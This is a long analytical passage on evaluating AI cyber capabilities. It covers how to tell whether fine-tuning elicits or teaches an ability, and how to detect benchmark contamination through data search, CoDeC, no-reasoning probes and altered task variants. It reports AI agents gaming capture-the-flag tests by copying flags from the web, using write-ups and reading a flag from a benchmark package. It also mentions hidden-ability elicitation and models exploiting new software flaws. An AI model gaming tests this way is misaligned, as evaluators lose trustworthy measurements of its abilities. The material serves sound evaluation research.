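Needing many examples to draw out an ability doesn't prove that the ability is new, either. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions to recover an ability they had themselves hidden.

Training a model on one family of tasks and testing it on another rules out simple replay of the training answers. Taylor and colleagues trained an ordinary model on one programming demonstration, and its score on a set of reasoning problems rose by 10 points, as much as when they trained it on those problems directly. The tic-tac-toe demonstration, however, did not produce strong gains on other tasks, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned a sequence of moves. A lack of transfer is harder to interpret than a gain, because a model may hide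 one ability while using the rest normally, and training on other tasks then does little to reveal it.

A learning curve shows how quickly the gain arrives. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that accuracy alone cannot separate eliciting from teaching, because a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer than it will predict new ones at the end:

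EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's surprisal on the i-th answer, in bits, just before it trains on that answer, and L is its average surprisal on new test examples after training. If L is 1 and the first four values of ℓ are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the sum of ℓᵢ − L is 4 bits. All of it comes from the first example, as one would expect if that example merely showed the model which existing skill to use. If the values are 5, 5, 4 and 3, the sum is already 13 bits and the model is still learning.

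Teaching a new skill takes longer because the examples have to cover every part of it. If a skill has ten equally common parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues predict that the gain per example will rise as coverage becomes nearly complete. Memorizing random answers leaves EDL near zero because it doesn't help with new examples.

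These predictions come from deliberately simple models of learning, so a real curve may be less regular. Learning the answer format can also cause a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The test examples have to be new, or memorized answers will count as learning.

Even if an evaluator shows that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability, that ability may not be planning. The training may have helped the model recall a solution it memorized in pre-training, so the evaluator also needs to check the original model for contamination.

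### What CTF-Dojo trained on

Zhuo and colleagues' main experiment illustrates the risk of choosing training examples by their answers. They had two models repeatedly attempt the CTF-Dojo challenges and kept records of the attempts that captured the flag, up to two per challenge. This left 486 records from 274 challenges. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them raised its average score on three other sets of challenges from 22.0% to 31.9%.

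Milner and colleagues object that each trajectory was checked only for a correct flag, not for how the flag was found. With repeated attempts, a lucky guess or a recalled solution passes this check as easily as a planned attack. Some attempts also used the write-ups as hints.

Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that overlapped with the tests. Where a challenge generated its own flag, they changed the flag on every run so a model couldn't recite an old one. They also deleted the write-ups from the trajectories and checked a 20% sample for reasoning that repeated or paraphrased them. But an agent that has read a write-up may go straight to the right file without giving a reason, which this check would miss. A model trained on such trajectories could learn to jump to the right step without first finding evidence for it.

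The largest model's score rose almost linearly with the number of trajectories. This looks more like teaching than the sudden release of a hidden ability, though an accuracy curve can't prove which it was.

An evaluator who wants to use such data could first label each trajectory with Milner and colleagues' categories, which distinguish flags that an agent obtained through a demonstrated attack from those it looked up, recalled, guessed or derived in its reasoning. They could then train one copy of the model on demonstrated attacks only and another on an unfiltered sample of the same size, and test both on old and new challenges. If the copy trained on unfiltered data does better only on the old challenges, it has probably learned shortcuts.

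## Checking whether the test was in the training data

A developer can look for contamination in the training data, but everyone else has to rely on indirect signs in the model's answers or token probabilities.

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley describe several ways a test can leak into training data. The data may contain only part of the test, its questions scattered among other documents, its answers without the questions, reworded items, or items surrounded by other material. They generally don't count a question without its answer as contamination.

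*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows why rewording is a problem. In one version of a math problem, Jack's stack of six books is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch, so the average book has 160 pages. In another, Maria has a pile of tomes with the same measurements. The answer is still 160, but the two versions share no run of eight words.

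| Method | Access needed | Leaks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text search | Training data | Paraphrases, translations, discussions of a solution |
| Search by meaning | Training data and a lot of computing | Discussions that reveal part of a solution without resembling the question |
| Image hashing | Training data | Redrawn pictures; questions that circulate without their picture |
| Filling in masked parts | Answers only | Paraphrases, translations, discussions of a solution |
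| CoDeC | Token probabilities | A few leaked questions in a mostly unseen test |
| Answering without reasoning | Answers only, plus altered questions | Leaks that help with the steps of a long task |

### Searching the training data

In the simplest search, the evaluator splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, looks for every run in the training data, and flags the question if enough of them turn up. A low cutoff flags questions that share only stock phrases with the training data, while a high one misses copies with small edits.

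Outsiders can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, the academic knowledge test they also used in their rewording experiment. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. This is weak evidence about any particular model's training data, because the developer may have filtered out those pages or collected others that the search engine didn't return.

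To find reworded test questions, a developer can search the training data by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search collects the training passages closest to each question, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is the same problem. Palavalli and colleagues note that this can catch reworded leaks but is expensive. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks of this kind. A forum post that names the flaw in a practice machine without describing the exercise would be harder to find, because it may not resemble the question.

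For images, Anthropic uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays much the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. It drops any training example containing an image whose fingerprint matches that of a test image. This filter did not fully protect CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic searched the pre-training data of Claude Mythos Preview for distinctive answers and confirmed that most of the question–answer pairs were there as text. It then tested altered versions of the questions, a method covered in the next section.

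Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with pictures from sources such as university exams and textbooks. It found a large share of the images in the training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Only a few charts and figures could be turned into equally hard variants, and results on those alone would have been a biased measure of the whole set. Anthropic therefore left MMMU-Pro out of the system card. This seems right for an ordinary benchmark, where other tests cover similar skills. Leaving out a dangerous-capability test is riskier, because readers may assume from the missing result that the model lacks the ability.

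Developers can also be wrong about what they trained on. Anthropic first wrote in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the only data it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, was the public training set. It later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test set. It replaced a chart of public test set scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

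Training on leaked test examples doesn't always help much more than training on similar examples. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an early language model, further training on the test examples from three summarization benchmarks. They gave other copies the same amount of training on similar examples that were not in the tests. The two groups mostly did equally well, so familiarity with the kind of task probably accounted for much of the gain.

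### Testing the model's memory of the questions

Someone who can see only a model's answers can hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar tried this in two ways. In one, they blanked out a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. In the other, they removed the longest substantial word from the question. On average, six models restored the exact text of the wrong option 14% of the time and the missing word 47%. When partial matches on the options were also counted, the two probes flagged 72.5% of the questions.

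That figure probably overstates contamination. Reddy and Karmakar compare the missing-word result with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but the rest of the sentence often makes the word easy to guess. A model can fill in "the French ___ of 1789" without having seen the question. Restoring a missing wrong option is better evidence because there are usually many plausible ones. A fairer baseline would be the model's accuracy on newly written questions in the same style, where it can only guess.

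Evaluators can also give the model the start of a question and see whether it can continue. Lan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers say they trained it on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Given the first 40% of each MATH problem, the model reached the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts for 39% of the original problems but only 19% of reworded ones. Rewording the problems weakened a check based on token probabilities even more.

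CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, also uses token probabilities but looks for a different effect. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Take an item from the test and record the average log-probability that the model gives its tokens.
2. Put one or more other items from the same test before it and measure again.
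3. Subtract the earlier figure from the later one to get Δ, the change in confidence.
4. Repeat this for every item and calculate the share for which confidence fell.

In symbols, the score for a test of N items is

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

where the bracket counts 1 if confidence in item xᵢ fell and 0 otherwise. If confidence falls for 85 items out of 100, the score is 85%. With an unfamiliar test, the extra items usually help because they show the model the style and subject. A model that has memorized the test already knows these, and the extra items disrupt the sequence it remembers.

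Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 open models whose training data is known. There was a 99.9% chance that a dataset the model had seen would score higher than an unseen one, compared with between 76% and 90% for three older methods. About 100 items were enough for a stable score.

Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they are closely related to the training data or because their items are so varied that the extra items act as noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

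A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test itself leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also rose on MMLU questions it had not seen. A model trained on many practice hacking challenges might therefore get a high CoDeC score on a public set that was never in its training data. CoDeC can also miss a small leak, because if five questions in a hundred leaked, the score would change by only about five points.

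### Taking the reasoning away

A model that has memorized an answer may still write out a full solution first, which makes recall hard to detect. Lan and colleagues therefore make the model answer immediately. With open models, they start the response with words that introduce the final answer. With closed models, they ask for only the answer. They then compare accuracy on the test with accuracy on a reference set, which they create by rewording each test question and changing its numbers. In the new version of the question about Jack's books, five notebooks have a total thickness of 15 inches, with 90 pages to the inch, so they average 270 pages each.

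With reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved 94.6% of reworded GSM8K problems that kept their original numbers and 96.2% of the renumbered ones. Without reasoning, it solved 42.3% and 33.2%. The model did better on the original numbers only when it could not write out its reasoning. Because it had never seen the new wording, this method can detect leaks that text matching would miss.

Lan and colleagues convert such a gap into a "contamination confidence" score. They start with a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. For p below about 0.37, they calculate

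B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)  and  C = B / (B + 1)

For larger values of p, C is 0.5. If p is 0.01, B is about 8 and C is about 0.89, which means that the probability of contamination is at most about 89%, assuming even odds beforehand. C is a poor measure of how much of the test leaked, because it depends heavily on the number of questions. In one experiment, a 10-point gap in accuracy gave a C of 0.58 with 50 questions and 1.00 with 1,000.

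In tests of commercial models, this method flagged GPT-4o on both GSM8K and a 500-problem subset of MATH. Without reasoning, GPT-4o solved 38% of the MATH problems and 33% of the renumbered ones. GPT-5.1 showed no significant gap on either test, though Lan and colleagues draw no conclusion about its training data. The method suits questions with short numerical answers. It is hard to apply to long agent tasks, because the agent can't skip the actions.

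Anthropic ran a similar check with BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. Without tools or its usual thinking, it scored 24.0%, though in some attempts it reasoned at length in its answer. Among the short attempts, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

An evaluator could adapt this to a hacking exercise by asking the model for the flag without giving it access to the target. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly recalled the flag from training. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the exercise wasn't in the training data, since some exercises generate a new flag for each run, and the model might remember the steps of the solution but not the flag.

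### Contaminating models on purpose

These methods look for contamination that has already happened. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured its effects directly in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* by training models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had 34, 62, 93, 153 or 344 million parameters. The test set contains 5,000 problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. For the largest model, one copy was about 0.02% of the training data and 100 copies were about 2%.

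Including up to 10 copies of the test in the training data made little difference to the scores. At around 100 copies, the scores rose sharply, and with the most copies they came close to 100%. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. In these experiments, the model always output its most probable next token.

A single copy did have a clear effect on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss for each number of copies R:

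L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here C is the compute used in training, C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls as C grows, and E is the loss the models would approach with unlimited compute. Without contamination, E was 3.594, and almost all the models trained with one copy of the test in their data had a lower loss than that. If the fitted curve holds, no amount of extra compute on clean data could match the effect of one copy.

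This is a large extrapolation from five small models. One copy also contains 5,000 MATH solutions in a distinctive format, so the models may partly have learned the format instead of memorizing individual solutions. Still, the result suggests that token probabilities can reveal a leak too small to change the score.

The researchers then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. The largest model never solved more than 0.04% of the altered problems, however many copies of the originals it had trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the gains came almost entirely from verbatim memorization. But the uncontaminated model of the same size also solved only 0.04% of the reworded problems, or two out of 5,000. These models had almost no ability to solve MATH problems, so they failed once the text no longer matched what they had memorized. A large model can both memorize a test and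 be able to solve it, as Qwen2.5-Math did with GSM8K. Unlike the small models, it also continued to show recall when the problems were reworded.

### Temperature, length and further training

Scores held steady up to a sampling temperature of about 0.56, then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on up to 10 copies of the test, but cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40. At higher temperatures, a model more often picks an unlikely token, which can make it depart from the memorized text.

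A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. With 316 copies of the test in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

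But each correct token also makes the next one easier to predict, because the model has more of the memorized text to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the t-th token usually follows E + A · t^(−α), where E is now the part that never goes away and A and α describe how the rest shrinks. The chance of reproducing a whole solution of T tokens is then approximately

P(T) ≈ exp[ −E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) · (T^(1−α) − 1) ]

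If E is well above zero, P falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, P falls more slowly but still approaches zero. For example, with A at 0.1 and α at 0.5, P is 17% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, P levels off. With A at 0.5 and α at 2, P is about 61% at both lengths, so the model can recite even a very long solution.

Dividing α by the temperature gives a rough estimate of the effect of sampling. A model with an α of 0.8 would have an effective value of 1.6 at a temperature of 0.5, which is high enough for it to keep following the memorized sequence. At a temperature of 1, the effective value would be 0.8, and the model would eventually deviate from the sequence.

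Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" because they expect real reasoning to survive it. Their experiment can't confirm this, since none of the models could solve many MATH problems by reasoning. A capable model might also make more mistakes at a high temperature. Before using this test, an evaluator should measure how much a high temperature lowers the score on new tasks of the same length.

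Further training can weaken the effect of contamination. When the researchers trained the models on up to 16 times as much data, all of it new, heavily contaminated models got worse at predicting the test solutions, while lightly contaminated ones got better. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems also reduced the loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and increased it for those that had seen more. The researchers suggest that the models with more copies forgot more memorized solutions than they gained in general skill. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to elicit its capabilities may therefore erase some memorized answers and lower its score.

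### Two judgments on SWE-bench

SWE-bench shows what contamination looks like in frontier models. It gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the fix, then runs hidden tests on the patch the model writes. Because the projects are public, the original fixes can easily end up in training data.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported signs of memorization in all three versions of SWE-bench that it examined. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then appeared to recall the original fix at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the human one and estimate the probability that it was memorized. The Claude model looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer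 would produce. A simpler program looked for matching comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the problem as possibly memorized for every model.

Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible cutoff for the auditor's probability. Before filtering, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed these leads by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cutoff, and it also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, although the model had probably memorized some of the harder problems.

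Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had said that the company would stop reporting scores on that version, partly because of contamination. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt each of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in different ways for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model produced details of both the problem and the fix when prompted with only a task's identification number.

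The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model had not solved them consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those they reviewed, often because the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. These flaws can increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a particular new parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

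Anthropic's analysis gives good reason to believe Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6, but it does not show that the model's 93.9% score on SWE-bench Verified fairly measures its ability. OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in about 82 tasks. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500, so it must have passed at least 50 of those 82. The model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. It may also have remembered small details like GPT-5.2's parameter and written the rest of the patch itself. An auditor looking for copied code could easily miss this.

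A test with little contamination can still be invalid. OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro because it had found less contamination there and no model had recited a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### What a contaminated score can still support

Suppose a model solves 70 out of 100 hacking tasks and the developer's threshold is 50. The evaluator flags 20 tasks as possibly contaminated, and the model solved 18 of them. Even if it recalled all 18 solutions, it solved 52 other tasks, so the contamination the evaluator found does not change the result.

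If the evaluator had instead flagged 60 tasks, of which the model solved 58, only 12 successes would remain among the 40 unflagged tasks. The evaluator could no longer conclude from the score that the model meets the cutoff. The evaluator also couldn't conclude that the model falls short, because the unflagged tasks may be harder and the model might have solved many of the flagged ones without having seen them. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, had trained on GSM8K problems but could still solve 96% of the renumbered ones, which an evaluator who dismissed its score because of that training would have missed. With so many tasks in doubt, the evaluator needs new evidence to make either finding.

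Finding no contamination does not prove that the model planned. A search can miss test items that were in the training data, and a model can solve a new task by following a memorized template.

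## Altering the task so that recall fails

A variant test compares a model's score on the original tasks with its score on altered versions of equal difficulty. It doesn't require access to training data, and it can catch recall that a contamination check misses, because the evaluator doesn't have to find the document the model learned from. When altering a task, the evaluator has to decide which memorized information the change should make useless.

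### Four kinds of change

Suppose a hacking exercise has three machines, and someone has posted a write-up of it online. A password stored on the first machine opens the second, which holds the flag. The third is a dead end. The evaluator can rename the machines and reword the description, change the password and the flag, move the password to the third machine, or build a new network.

| Change | Recall that stops working | Recall that can still succeed |
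|---|---|---|
| New names and wording | Answers cued by the familiar text | The old answer, if it is still correct; the old steps |
| New values, so the answer changes | The old answer | The old steps, carried out on the new values |
| One changed dependency, so the old plan fails | The old steps | General methods for this kind of task |
| New tasks written after the training cutoff | Anything specific to one task | Familiar patterns in a new setting |

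Renaming the exercise is the easiest change to make and the least effective. A model that needs the title to recall the write-up will fail, but one that recognizes the files can still recall it and, if the flag is unchanged, submit the flag immediately.

If the evaluator changes the flag, they can also count how often the model submits the original one. A model that does so has almost certainly recalled it, since the original flag is no longer anywhere in the exercise. A few such submissions can be better evidence of recall than a gap of several points between two scores. But a model that remembers the write-up can still follow its steps and arrive at the new flag.

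Moving the password also makes the remembered steps fail. As on the map of six towns, the old route no longer reaches the goal, and the model has to notice this and look elsewhere. With only three machines, the model could find the password by searching all of them, so the altered network should have enough places to look that blind search rarely works in the time allowed.

Writing new tasks takes the most work, and a recent date doesn't guarantee that a task is new. A developer's stated cutoff may apply only to pre-training, while the fine-tuning data is more recent. Authors also reuse ideas, so a recent contest challenge may be a 2019 puzzle with a different story. Someone who knows the field should look for similar earlier tasks before the evaluator counts a task as unseen.

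### Keeping the difficulty equal

A harder variant of a task lowers the score even if the model recalled nothing. When Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names in their planning tasks, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer, even though the tasks were new.

One solution is to make the same change to private tasks that no model can have seen. The drop on those tasks shows what the change costs by itself, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the effect of recall:

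recall effect ≈ (O_public − V_public) − (O_private − V_private)

O is the score on the original tasks and V is the score on the variants. If scores fall from 80% to 60% on the public tasks and from 70% to 62% on the private ones, the estimate is 20 − 8 = 12 points. The private tasks need to resemble the public ones. The estimate is also noisier than a single gap between O and V because it combines four scores.

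An evaluator without private tasks can check whether the original and altered versions are equally hard by randomly assigning people who have seen neither to one of them, then comparing success rates and times. An older model can replace these people at lower cost if its training ended before the originals came out and it can solve a fair share of them. For formal tasks such as route-finding, a program can count the steps and dead ends in each version. The evaluator should remove badly matched pairs before running the model under test, because afterwards it is tempting to remove pairs that gave inconvenient results.

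### A hundred altered chart questions

Anthropic used this method on CharXiv, the set of chart questions, most of which had leaked into Claude Mythos Preview's training data. It altered 100 items by hand, changing either the question or the image. For example, a question about the second-highest series on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Each change made the original answer wrong, so a model that relied on memorized answers should have done worse on the altered items.

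Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably did not contribute meaningfully to Mythos Preview's CharXiv score of 86.1% without tools.

This is probably right, but the rise needs an explanation. Changing a question shouldn't make a model better at reading charts, so either the altered items were slightly easier or the models were lucky. If the new items were 8 points easier and memorization had been worth 5 points, scores would still have risen by 3 points. Anthropic aimed only for approximately equal difficulty, and could have checked how close it came by testing both versions on a group of people or an older model. The result is also weak evidence about long tasks, because a chart question takes only a few steps, while one remembered detail in a hacking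 exercise can save hours of searching.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 original tasks and 48 out of 100 variants. If the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.070

The gap is 12 points with a standard error of 7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 26. Recall may therefore account for anywhere from none to two-fifths of the model's successes.

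Pairing usually narrows this range. The evaluator makes each variant from one original and looks at the pairs where the results differ. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model solved only the original, c the number in which it solved only the variant, and n the total number of pairs. Then

gap = (b − c) / n  and  SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b is 18 and c is 6, the gap is still 12 points, but the standard error falls to about 4.7 and the interval runs from about 3 to 21. Pairing helps because tasks that are easy or hard in both versions no longer add noise. If the model is so erratic that b is 30 and c is 18, the standard error is 6.8, and pairing hardly reduces it.

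Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, to 3.5 points for independent sets and 2.4 for pairs like those in the first example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 270 tasks of each kind, or about 125 such pairs. Many hacking tests have far fewer. Writing ten variants of one original doesn't make up for having too few tasks, because a model that misses the idea behind the original will tend to fail all ten. Repeated attempts reduce the random variation in each task's result, but not the variation that comes from which tasks the evaluator chose.

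### Drops, rises and thresholds

If the score drops, the original score probably overstated what the model can do on unfamiliar tasks, and the evaluator should compare the variant score with the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 40 out of 100. The model that fell from 60 to 48 still passes, though not by much given the sampling error. It solved those 48 tasks even though the remembered answers no longer worked, so the drop doesn't show that it can't plan. If the pass mark were 55, the drop would reverse the finding, and the evaluator would have to check that the variants weren't harder than the original tasks before accepting the new result.

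If the score doesn't drop, the kind of recall that the change defeats does not explain the original score. This holds only if the confidence interval for the change in score is narrow enough to exclude a drop that would matter, and with 20 tasks it rarely is. Other kinds of recall may still contribute. For example, a model that does equally well after renaming could be following a remembered plan.

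If a model scores higher on the variants than on the original task, the result means the same as no drop, once the evaluator has checked that the variants aren't easier. Until then, the higher score is not a good reason to declare that the model has reached a threshold, and easier variants could be offsetting a drop caused by the loss of recall.

The threshold also determines which change to make. For Anthropic's CB-1, where accurate recall counts, new values or new questions are enough to show whether the model knows the subject or has only memorized the test. For CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, the evaluator needs changed dependencies or new tasks, because a model could pass the easier variants with a remembered plan.

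### Old challenges and live contests

Hacking contests regularly produce new challenges. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live capture-the-flag contests held in 2025 and compared the results with their results on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests between 2017 and 2023. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two agent frameworks, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. To avoid distorting the contests, all the agents shared one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge.

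On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. The two sets contain different challenges, so the gap could reflect difficulty as well as contamination, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate the two. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, suggest broadly similar difficulty, but the comparison is coarse. All three models did between 2.2 and 2.4 times as well on the old set. Such a uniform ratio would be expected if the old challenges were simply easier, but it could also arise if models from three companies had trained on the same public write-ups.

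The researchers then gave one of the frameworks web search, and its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a public write-up. One agent installed a software package that came with the benchmark and read the flag from it. Successes rose from 68 to 130 out of 540, a gain of 62, so the 71 lookups could account for all of it. These cases are test-time lookup, which an evaluator can prevent by cutting off web access.

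In these 71 cases, the agents found the flags on the web during the test. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study but misreports the cases as "memorization events" in which agents retrieved flags from their training data. It also reports that success fell by 29% after the researchers excluded these events, but that figure comes from a separate experiment that excluded no events. In that experiment, Lee and colleagues told two models not to use any pre-trained knowledge about the challenge, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360.

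Even when described correctly, the 29% is weak evidence of recall. A model may not be able to ignore what it remembers, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. If the runs were independent, the drop of 3.9 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. An evaluator who relied on the survey would also wrongly conclude that the remedy is to block web access, which doesn't stop a model from recalling flags it has memorized.

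### Asking for the flag without the files

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for recall more directly. They used 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Twenty-seven came from picoCTF, a contest for high school students, and 61 from the NYU collection.

They first asked models for each flag from the description alone, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each matched at least four consecutive characters in 25.9% of the flags, and OpenAI's programming model Codex did so in 18.5%. On the NYU challenges, no model produced a complete flag, and at most 3.3% of answers matched in part. The two exact flags are strong evidence of memorization. The partial matches are weaker evidence because flags are often phrases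 related to the challenge, so a model could guess a few characters.

The researchers then renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions and reran three models on the ones they had already solved.

| Model | picoCTF, either change | NYU, renamed | NYU, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | At most 5 points lower | 7.7 points lower | 7.7 points lower |
| Codex | At most 5 points lower | 18.8 points lower | 12.5 points lower |
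| GPT-5 | At most 5 points lower | 30.0 points lower | 25.0 points lower |

Oddly, the scores fell most on the challenges whose flags the models didn't know. One reason may be that neither change affected the flag, so a model that had memorized a picoCTF flag could still use it.

The drops may also partly reflect chance, because Benkraouda and colleagues reran only the challenges a model had already solved, with one attempt each. Suppose a model always solves ten challenges and has a 50% chance on each of twenty others. It solves about 20 in the first run. If it tries those 20 again with nothing changed, it solves about 15, so its success rate appears to fall from 100% to 75%. This should affect the NYU challenges more, because the three models solved only 28–48% of them at first, compared with 82–93% of the picoCTF ones. The samples are also small. Codex's drops are the size they would be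 if it lost three and then two challenges out of 16.

The researchers conclude that the models use both analysis and memorization. That seems right, since most successes survived both changes, but the size of the drops is weak evidence of how much the models recalled. Rerunning the unaltered challenges, including the ones the models had failed, would have shown how much of each drop was due to chance. A stronger variant would also change the program so that it produced a different flag.

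### Newly disclosed flaws

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical level in cybersecurity, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra used these flaws to run code of its choice much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far fewer output tokens.

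These flaws are newer than the ones in the public test, so memorized answers to that test can't explain Astra's lead. But a gap between a model's scores on the two tests would not measure recall, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. During the evaluation, Astra also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't yet know about, which is the kind of ability the Critical threshold concerns.

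### Private networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, ending when the agent copies data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 out of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 out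 of 10.

Cyber ranges test planning better than single challenges do, because what the agent finds on one machine determines what it can do on the next. The agent may recall every technique it uses, but it still has to work out which one fits. The number of steps completed is often more informative than the number of full successes, because an agent that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish all 32 steps of a range only about 27% of the time.

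A private range becomes less private as details about it are published. AISI has published a description of The Last Ones, so a good result on it from a model trained since then is slightly weaker evidence of planning. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces ranges that are open from the start, so other researchers can reproduce its results, but later models may train on the ranges.

The designers of The Last Ones also planted a route, a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find. A model trained on descriptions of many such exercises could guess what to look for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times and that an infrastructure fault stopped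 its twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had nearly completed The Last Ones.

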